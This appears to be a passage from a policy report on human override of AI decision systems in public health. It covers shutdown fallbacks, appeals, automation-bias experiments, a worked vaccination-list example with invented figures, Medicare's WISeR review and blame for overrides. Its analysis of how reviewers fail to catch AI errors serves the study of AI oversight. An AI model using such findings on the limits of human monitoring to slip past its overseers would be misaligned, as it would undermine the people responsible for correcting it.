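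Checking each output before it takes effect works well for routine reminders but badly in an outbreak. The comptroller found that contact tracing was most effective when the quarantine order came within 24 to 48 hours of a positive test. A slow check before each order could have used up that time. In such a case, it makes more sense to issue the order first and decide appeals within hours.

Planners should also compare the harm from each kind of mistake. QCovid's defaults erred towards including people, which was reasonable when inclusion brought voluntary advice and an earlier vaccine, but would be much harder to defend for a compulsory quarantine.

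### What takes over after a shutdown

In March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court imposed an override from outside, after four civil society organisations challenged the law that authorised the tracking. The court ruled six to one that the government could no longer give the security service unlimited authority to collect phone location data for contact tracing, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Surveillance Technology against COVID19*. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that the government had until 14 March to limit tracking to confirmed carriers who refused to answer questions.

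The fallback was interviews by human contact tracers, which had been a weak alternative the previous summer. In a sample of 76 investigations from June and July 2020, about 64% began four or more days after the positive test. In early September Israel had one investigator for every 9,000 people, compared with one for every 4,000 in Germany.

A shutdown at that time might have caused health officials to miss up to about a quarter of patients until they were diagnosed. According to figures from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, tracking alone had already identified as contacts 24% of the patients diagnosed between 1 July and 2 September 2020. Interviews alone had identified 35%, both methods 17%, and neither method 24%. Without tracking, interviewers would probably have found some of the patients whom only tracking had identified.

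The fallback was much stronger by the time of the ruling. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) reports that about 3,000 interviewers were working at the peak in November 2020. They completed at least 95% of investigations when there were no more than 3,000 new cases a day, though only 89% at the worst point in January 2021. Investigations usually started 5 to 12 hours after a positive test, which missed the two-hour target but was far faster than in the summer. Tracking had also become less useful, finding only 9% of patients in January, according to All Israel News. The same court order would probably have harmed contact tracing more in July 2020 than it did in March 2021.

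England ended its shielding programme in September 2021 and replaced it with narrower support. NHS England (2021) told clinicians that changes they made to a patient's risk status would no longer be captured after the list closed. NHS Digital would remain able to identify high-risk patients again if, for example, the virus evolved to escape vaccines. Jenny Harries, who led the UK Health Security Agency, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that the health service then offered treatments, booster vaccines and free tests to about 1.8 million people who remained at higher risk despite vaccination, mostly because of weak immune systems.

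A shutdown can leave people without help if nobody has prepared a fallback. For instance, the US charity that withdrew the Tessa chatbot was about to close its human helpline. A fallback needs staff, up-to-date contact details and regular practice. Without these, managers may keep a faulty system running because they have no alternative.

### Appeals by the people affected

Affected people can also ask for a decision to be reconsidered, and they often know things that aren't in any record. For example, a woman may know that her diabetes ended after she gave birth, and a man ordered to quarantine may know that he had lent his phone to his brother.

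To appeal, people need to know that a decision exists, why it was made and whom to contact. The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to change the decision. Israel's text messages at least told people they were under an order. People a system leaves out usually hear nothing, so they don't know there is anything to appeal.

A programme may correctly select people and still fail to reach them. The original shielding list in 2020 started with 1.3 million people, and doctors' reviews added another 900,000 by early May. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found in *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* that the programme could not reach 375,000 people on the list by phone because their health records had missing or wrong numbers.

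Appeals can also mislead managers about where a rule fails, because they are likely to come from people with time, confidence and a working phone. Managers who rely on appeals alone might fix the rule for those people and never learn that it also fails people who don't appeal.

QCovid had a partial remedy. GPs could see which of their patients the system had assessed but not added to the list, some of whom were close to the threshold, so a GP could review a patient who had never heard of the model. But this information covered only people whom NHS Digital had assessed, so GPs could not use it to find anyone left out of the assessment by mistake. A programme can reduce this gap by also checking a random sample of everyone it did not select.

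### Override as a condition of purchase

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, propose making review a condition for using AI agents that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa. One of their examples is software in Tanzania that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays and is designed to work where no radiologist is available. Brown and Yamoah write that patients are not told that AI has analysed their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result.

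Brown and Yamoah argue that no such agent should produce a clinical outcome that is final and unreviewable. Before a health ministry or hospital buys a system, it should check that a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking effect until a professional has reviewed it. If they can't, Brown and Yamoah consider the system unfit to deploy, however accurate it is. They focus on procurement because the region has few enforceable AI rules, while a buyer can add conditions to a contract immediately.

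The proposal is difficult in practice because clinics use this software to make up for a lack of people to read X-rays. A contract would therefore have to specify who carries out the review, perhaps a radiologist in another city, and how quickly. Brown and Yamoah describe their principles as hypotheses and call for research on whether overrides are feasible in clinics with few resources.

A right to request review also does little for a patient whom the software wrongly clears, because that patient believes they are healthy. They may become sicker and infect others. A buyer could address this by requiring a professional to re-read a random sample of negative results. Before signing, the buyer could also ask the supplier to demonstrate a case override, a rule change and a shutdown, and to show that the clinic can retrieve its records if the system is off.

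### An override in a vaccination programme

Suppose a city wants to vaccinate 40,000 people over 65 against flu. Every Monday an AI system chooses 2,000 of them for phone calls, which begin on Wednesday. Outreach workers can correct individual entries. The programme manager can change a rule with a second person's approval, and either the manager or the public health doctor on duty can shut the system down without asking the supplier. If the system is shut down, staff use a list of unvaccinated residents, oldest first, as they have practised.

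Suppose that one week a pharmacy's computer wrongly records 1,200 people in one district as vaccinated, so the system skips them. The response could go as follows (all figures are invented).

1. **Monday morning: the check.** The manager compares the new list with earlier ones. The district has 145 calls instead of its usual 200. The city has agreed to investigate any fall of more than a quarter, so she looks for the cause.

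2. **Monday afternoon: the case override.** A resident asks at her clinic why nobody has called her, and learns that the system lists her as vaccinated. An outreach worker corrects the entry, adds her to the week's calls and records the reason as "wrong vaccination record".

3. **Tuesday: the rule override.** The manager uses that reason to search the vaccination records and finds 1,200 entries from the same pharmacy on the same day. She decides that the system should ignore them until someone has checked them. Some of these people may really have had the vaccine, but an unnecessary call does little harm, while a missed vaccination could leave someone unprotected in an outbreak. Callers will ask about recent vaccinations before they book anyone in.

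4. **Tuesday evening: the test.** A technician applies the change to a copy of last month's data to make sure that it doesn't distort the lists for other districts. A clinician who did not propose the change approves it.

5. **Wednesday morning: the fallback.** If the corrected list is not ready by nine o'clock, callers in the district use the oldest-first list. If the same fault has appeared in several districts, the duty doctor shuts the system down and every caller uses that list.

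6. **The following weeks: the repair.** Staff contact all 1,200 people, including those who never complained. At 300 extra calls a week this takes four weeks, so they start with the oldest. They write to or visit anyone without a working phone number.

7. **The restart.** The manager removes the temporary rule once the pharmacy has sent corrected data and staff have confirmed a sample of 50 entries with the residents themselves. The log shows who made each decision and when, the old and new rules, and how many of the 1,200 people staff reached and vaccinated.

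## Do people catch the errors of a system they oversee?

An override helps only if someone notices that the system is wrong. The reviewer must also leave correct outputs alone, which can be just as hard. Most experiments on whether people do both come from clinical care and child protection, and their results are mixed.

### When oversight beats the system alone

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone needs a follow-up call, and a reviewer can reverse any of them. Three numbers determine whether the review improves accuracy:

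- a is the probability that the system is right.
- h is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

With review, the share of correct decisions is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h. This is higher than a, the system's own accuracy, only if:

(1 − a)h > af

A reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only by correcting more decisions than they spoil. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct decisions adds about 48 mistakes, so they have to catch nearly all of the system's 50 errors to break even. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the same rate of wrong overrides would add 30 mistakes, and catching 31 of the system's 400 errors would be enough to reduce the total.

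| System's accuracy (a) | Share of errors the reviewer must catch if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 60% | More than 7.5% |
| 80% | More than 20% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 95% | More than 95% |
| 99% | Impossible, even if the reviewer catches every error |

The better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the flu programme, a missed vaccination does far more harm than an unnecessary call. If correcting one error did ten times as much good as adding one did harm, a reviewer of the 95% system would need to catch only 9.5% of its errors.

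Review can also limit the harm when a system breaks down. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs. When the system is right 95% of the time, review lowers accuracy to about 93%. If a fault cuts the system's accuracy to 60%, review raises it to 77%. On these figures, review improves average accuracy if the fault is present more than about 12% of the time. This assumes that the reviewer still catches half of all errors when the system starts to fail.

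### A system that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch the errors of an AI they oversee. The 48 participants judged 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

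The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, so participants did worse than it would have done alone. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so they corrected 58% of the errors.

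Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change it. The accuracy of these unaided first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, people with AI advice corrected some of the AI's errors and were more accurate than the AI, but they were less accurate than people who got no advice.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

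Making people decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make them think before they see a machine's answer. It showed no sign of helping here. In the last block, those who decided first scored 52% and those who saw the advice first scored 65%, though with 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Some participants gave up correct answers. Their confidence in their own first answers fell over the experiment even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

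Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants did not meet the first standard when the AI performed well, or the second when it performed poorly. But they worked in a laboratory with no patient to examine, and real systems rarely deteriorate so sharply within 40 cases. A slower decline might be even harder to notice.

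### Wrong labels on 60 patients

The participants in that study never learned whether their answers were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors this information in two online experiments and found that they still trusted a faulty AI. The experiments had 105 and 118 participants, who said they were practising doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The drug helped both groups equally in the first experiment and helped nobody in the second. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

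| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

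In the first experiment, the doctors trusted the labels and gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. As a result, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. A doctor who looked only at recovery rates would conclude that the labels were right. If the doctors had treated both groups equally often, about five more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered.

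A programme that calls only the people its system selects has a similar problem, because it learns little about how the others would have responded.

The results of the second experiment need another explanation, since patients recovered equally often whatever the doctors did. Vinas and colleagues point to a causal illusion, in which people who often give a treatment and often see patients recover tend to credit the treatment.

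The doctors' initial trust in the classification is easy to defend. They knew nothing about the disease, doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested, and nobody had told them whether this one had been validated. But by the sixtieth patient they had seen enough to question it. The participants' professional status was self-reported.

### Experience, and good advice ignored

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output unchecked, is weaker in experts but does not disappear. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The experiment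 had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of these mistakes might have happened without the suggestions.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. Nine readers assessed scans, including some on which the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each group made only 30 such readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the study is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts.

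People can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by ignoring correct advice. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, tested an AI they had developed to detect a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans with and without its help. Half the scans showed severe disease, and the AI identified all 100. It also flagged 18 of the other 100, all with moderate disease and signs of heart damage.

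The cardiologists found 79.4% of the severe cases on their own and 83.8% with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). Someone who always followed the AI would have found every severe case but raised 18 false alarms. None of the five cardiologists accepted its advice consistently, though they finished each scan about 24% faster with it. Less experienced cardiologists seemed more willing to follow the AI, but five readers are too few to be sure.

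Doctors also seem to underuse language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in American courts, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

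Experience may therefore raise both h and f. A confident expert is less likely to follow the system's advice, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Whether this helps patients depends on how often the system is right.

### What child protection workers could see

Some of the best evidence that people can resist a faulty system comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. After the algorithm launched in August 2016, the fault made some scores wrong, in many cases because the database returned a zero in place of the family's actual history.

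De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the algorithm should have given in 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Staff were as likely to investigate families that should have received the highest rating as families that did, even when the algorithm had understated the risk by more than 12 points.

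Later events supported many of these decisions. Among families in the same range of scores, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose risk the algorithm had understated, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated cases scored too high about as often as correctly scored ones. For the highest-risk reports, the system recommended an investigation and staff needed a supervisor's approval to refuse. They refused 34% of these recommendations overall, and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault. Some refusals of correctly scored cases were probably sound too, since the score was only one reason to investigate.

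The workers had two advantages over the people in the laboratory experiments. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, information the algorithm did not have. They could also open the family's records and see the history that the algorithm had read as zero. The people judging heart sounds had only the recording and a few details about the patient, and the doctors treating imaginary patients had only a label and a result.

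The workers also knew how to do the job without a score because they had done so for years. This experience may matter as new staff replace them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived.

However, the workers corrected individual cases without finding the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score. It is also unclear whether workers recognised a bad score or relied on what they already knew about the family. Either would protect the child, but only recognising a bad score would be likely to lead someone to repair the system.

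Two randomised trials suggest that a risk score can help workers who remain free to use their own judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 child protection cases in an American county, where teams of about five social workers decided whom to investigate. Some teams could see an algorithm's score, which they were free to ignore. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although those teams did not investigate more families overall.

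The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool gave them more time to consider information unavailable to the algorithm, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide would have been illegal and impractical.

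The other trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 children over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials show that a score can improve decisions. Neither introduced errors on purpose, so they provide less evidence about how well staff would cope with a faulty score.

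### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The worse results are expected from the break-even condition, because a person who is less accurate than the system will often spoil more decisions than they correct.

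The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The average person with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put them ahead of about 70% of people without it. But among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

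Both analyses cover far more than oversight, including writing and other creative work. The newer one excludes the simpler predictive models behind most call lists and risk scores, so the 2024 analysis is a better guide to those. The newer analysis may also contain mistakes made by the AI agents that read the papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses draw on largely separate sets of studies, and both suggest that adding a person to a strong AI system does not, on average, make it more accurate.

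This is not enough to decide whether to keep a person involved. An average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare, serious failures, and a programme may want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone accountable for it.

### Remedies

An AI's explanation could help people spot faulty reasoning, but a plausible one can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that explanations increase over-reliance. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In their newer analysis, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Explanations may improve average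 results without helping people catch errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors took part and that those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with sound advice scored 84.9%, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

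Training did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Vicente and Matute tested whether information about an AI's accuracy helps people catch its errors. They asked 175 students to classify 60 images of tissue from imaginary patients. The AI was wrong on all 10 images of one type and right on the other 50. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy got 29% of those ten images wrong, compared with 20% for students who had read that the AI was right 80% of the time and 13% for those who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. The last two statements mean the same thing, and the difference between those groups was not significant.

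The warning made students more likely to reject wrong advice (h) but not more likely to reject correct advice (f). In a later experiment, however, people who had AI help and a warning made more errors than people who worked alone. People can know how often a system fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The students who had received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, fairly close to the true rate of 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other students did.

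**Showing uncertainty.** A system can display its confidence in each answer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies of this. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's confidence was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI's confidence was low but did not help non-experts. Such a display is least useful when the system is wrong but its confidence is high, which is when people most need a warning.

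Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound experiment because people gave up their own answers. The opposite happened in real child protection meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Some teams could see a risk score, but only after discussing the report and forming a view.

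Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Nobody questioned scores that matched the team's judgment, and workers usually explained away those that didn't, for example by noting that a score relied on the family's history. This objection was reasonable because the score did not reflect the new report, but a team gains little from a score if it always finds a reason to dismiss it.

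People's confidence in their own judgment may explain the difference. The participants judging heart sounds worked alone on a hard task, with an AI they believed was 96% accurate. The child protection teams had already reached agreement and had information that the tool lacked. Deciding first seems to preserve people's existing confidence, so it is most likely to help those who have good evidence of their own.

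**Dividing the work.** In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is again a correlation, but it fits the child protection studies. A person adds more by supplying information the system lacks than by repeating its work with the same data.

### What applies to public health staff

None of these experiments tested people who run call lists, allocate medicines or monitor outbreaks. The break-even condition still applies to them because it is arithmetic. Automation bias probably affects them too, because it has appeared in students and in doctors with and without training in AI. Its strength among health promotion staff is unknown, as are their values of h and f. A programme could estimate h and f by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs.

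The closest evidence from a population programme is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together in screening, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

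Skills may also fade. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors who had begun using AI routinely were later tested without it. They found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a reviewer's skill could decline the longer a system works well.

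Access to separate evidence is likely to matter most. A GP checking a patient's QCovid result could consult the medical record and might know the patient personally, much like the workers in Allegheny County. But a health worker using the call list in India, however well trained or vigilant, could not notice that it had left out a woman she had never heard of. The pharmacists who reviewed medicine allocations in Sierra Leone were probably in between, since they knew their districts but could not easily check a forecast of demand.

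Public health staff also make decisions that depend on each other, which these experiments barely cover. When a list has 300 places, adding one person means removing another. A nurse may know that a particular woman needs a call, but to improve the list, the nurse would also have to know who would lose least by giving up a place, and she may never have met that person. Even if she is right about the woman she adds, her override could make the list worse by removing someone who needed the call more.

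Errors in a rule can also be hard to notice. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the label was wrong for whole groups of patients, and doctors who saw the patients one at a time failed to notice. A simple table of the first experiment's results would have made the error much clearer, because it would have shown that roughly 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups (about 19 of 27 in one and about 12 of 17 in the other). Health workers also see their cases one at a time, but a programme manager can ask for such a table. The experiments did not test whether managers would read it correctly and change the rule as a result.

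## What stops people from using an override they have?

A reviewer who suspects that a system is wrong may still not override it, because doing so takes time, may require an explanation to a manager, and puts the reviewer's name on the result. Most of the evidence about what deters people comes from health insurance and clinical care, where professionals often have the formal power to overrule a system but may face consequences for using it.

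### The cost of disagreeing

Suppose a nurse checks an AI system's call list and believes there is a probability p that one of its decisions is wrong. A wrong decision does one unit of harm, whether she or the system makes it. Changing the entry costs her e units of effort. If she changes it and turns out to be mistaken, she also suffers k units of blame, but nobody blames her for going along with the system. If she counts costs to herself the same as harm to others, she will override only when:

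p > (1 + k + e) / (2 + k)

| Effort (e) | Blame for a mistaken override (k) | How sure she must be that the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | More than 75% |
| 0 | 3 | More than 80% |
| 0.5 | 3 | More than 90% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a conscientious person could leave an entry alone while being 85% sure that it is wrong.

Some reluctance to override is useful because it prevents mistaken overrides. Most of the American bail judges described earlier would have made better decisions if they had overruled the algorithm less often. But the effort an override takes and the blame it can bring also discourage reviewers with good judgement.

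### Time, targets and pay

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which covers more than a dozen treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have to request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI.

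On paper, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs WISeR, gives clinicians a decisive role. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's rules. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician, and CMS audits the companies' decisions.

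Doctors have reported refusals that are hard to reconcile with such a review. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes a radiologist in Oklahoma who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, then received a refusal that cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. In *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026), Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association said some doctors doubted that a trained physician was reviewing refusals. The companies say that people make the final decisions, and the head of the Oklahoma contractor said he had not heard of its AI making things up.

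These reports do not show whether the clinician read the whole record and misunderstood it, or approved a faulty summary without opening the record. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures do not show how clinicians reviewed the requests either. CMS chose these treatments because it thought doctors overused them, so some of the refusals were presumably correct.

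In March, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the programme's guidance, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. Hanson adds that CMS's letters to the contractors do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

The companies have a financial reason to uphold the AI's refusals. The reviewing clinicians work for the companies, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*, and CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save. The American Heart Association put this share at 10–20%. At 15%, and ignoring other adjustments, a company would earn $150 for refusing a $1,000 treatment and nothing for approving it, so it would lose that $150 if a clinician overruled the AI's refusal.

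CMS has tried to counter this incentive. A company earns nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient gets reversed, is paid only once per patient for a given treatment, and must review resubmissions at its own expense. It is also paid less if it scores badly for accuracy and speed, but EFF found that a low score cuts payments by only 5–10%, which would reduce the $150 to no less than $135.

Reversals may also be too rare to remove the incentive. According to Howie, more than 75% of appeals against refusals succeed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, but 82% of people do not pursue the matter after the first refusal. If WISeR followed the same pattern, appeals would reverse only about 14% of refusals (18% × 75%). The true figure could be higher because WISeR lets doctors resubmit requests without limit.

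Deadlines add to the pressure. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. A rushed system can also approve requests without review. The Ohio contractor told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. That spared patients wrongful refusals, but it meant nobody was checking for waste.

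Cigna, a large American insurer, provides an older example of rapid review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software, simple by current standards, flagged treatments that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though a patient could still face the bill. A lawyer for patients in a class action against the company wrote in The Contrarian's *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare* that the courts had allowed the case to proceed.

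WISeR and Cigna's reviews concern insurance coverage, whereas in health promotion nobody earns a fee by, for example, leaving a mother off a call list in India. But an employer that sets a caseload also decides how much time staff have to question a result. If an outreach worker has a target of 40 calls in an eight-hour day and spends 24 minutes correcting a wrong record, she will make two fewer calls. A manager who counts only calls will think her less productive than a colleague who noticed the same error and ignored it.

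The employer can protect time for checking and count a justified correction as completed work. In two hours a day, a reviewer can spend four minutes on each of 30 cases, but only 36 seconds on each of 200. An agency that hires a contractor can also pay for the checking regardless of the result. Medicare already pays its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. The companies in WISeR all earn a share of the savings, so their results cannot show whether paying for the checking instead would lead to better decisions.

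Extra effort does not always stop people from overriding a system. Child protection staff in Allegheny County often rejected the system's strongest recommendations, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They could use what the caller had told them to explain why they disagreed, which is much harder for someone who has only a few seconds to read a file.

### Who takes the blame

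Experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025, suggest that doctors have reason to fear disagreeing with AI. The participants were eligible for jury duty in the United States, according to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They judged two invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. One patient suffered irreversible brain damage after a missed bleed, and the other died of lung cancer.

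*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which participants judged a brain case and a cancer case against a radiologist who had wrongly read a scan as normal. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also judged the scan to be normal, so agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist some protection even though the mistake was the same.

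Participants were also less likely to side with the plaintiff if they learned the AI's error rate. Suppose an AI flags 100 of every 1,000 scans and only ten of the flagged patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will be right nine times out of ten, so missing a bleed looks less careless. Without knowing the error rate, a juror may assume the AI is nearly always right.

The experiments cover doctors who missed something the AI had correctly flagged, but not doctors who spotted a tumour and then accepted the AI's wrong all-clear. Unlike the experiments, real trials have expert witnesses and jurors who deliberate, and there are few legal precedents so far. Still, a doctor who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to accept every alarm and order another test. Bernstein worries that this could raise costs and make patients anxious.

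The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a broader version of this problem the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control panel's design had misled them.

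Researchers at Johns Hopkins University describe a similar shift in medicine. They found that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators, because doctors appear to control the technology. Having an override can therefore make a person's position worse, because others can say that the person could have stopped the error, even if that person had no realistic chance of finding it.

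Public health staff rarely face malpractice suits over a call list, but they can face complaints, disciplinary action or a public inquiry. A manager who changes a rule has her name on the record, whereas there may be nothing to connect her with the harm if she leaves a bad rule alone.

An employer can promise not to punish justified overrides, but it has to define "justified" in advance. A fair test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Managers should apply the same test to people who accept a wrong output. Equal blame for both kinds of mistake would lower the nurse's threshold from 80% back to 50%.

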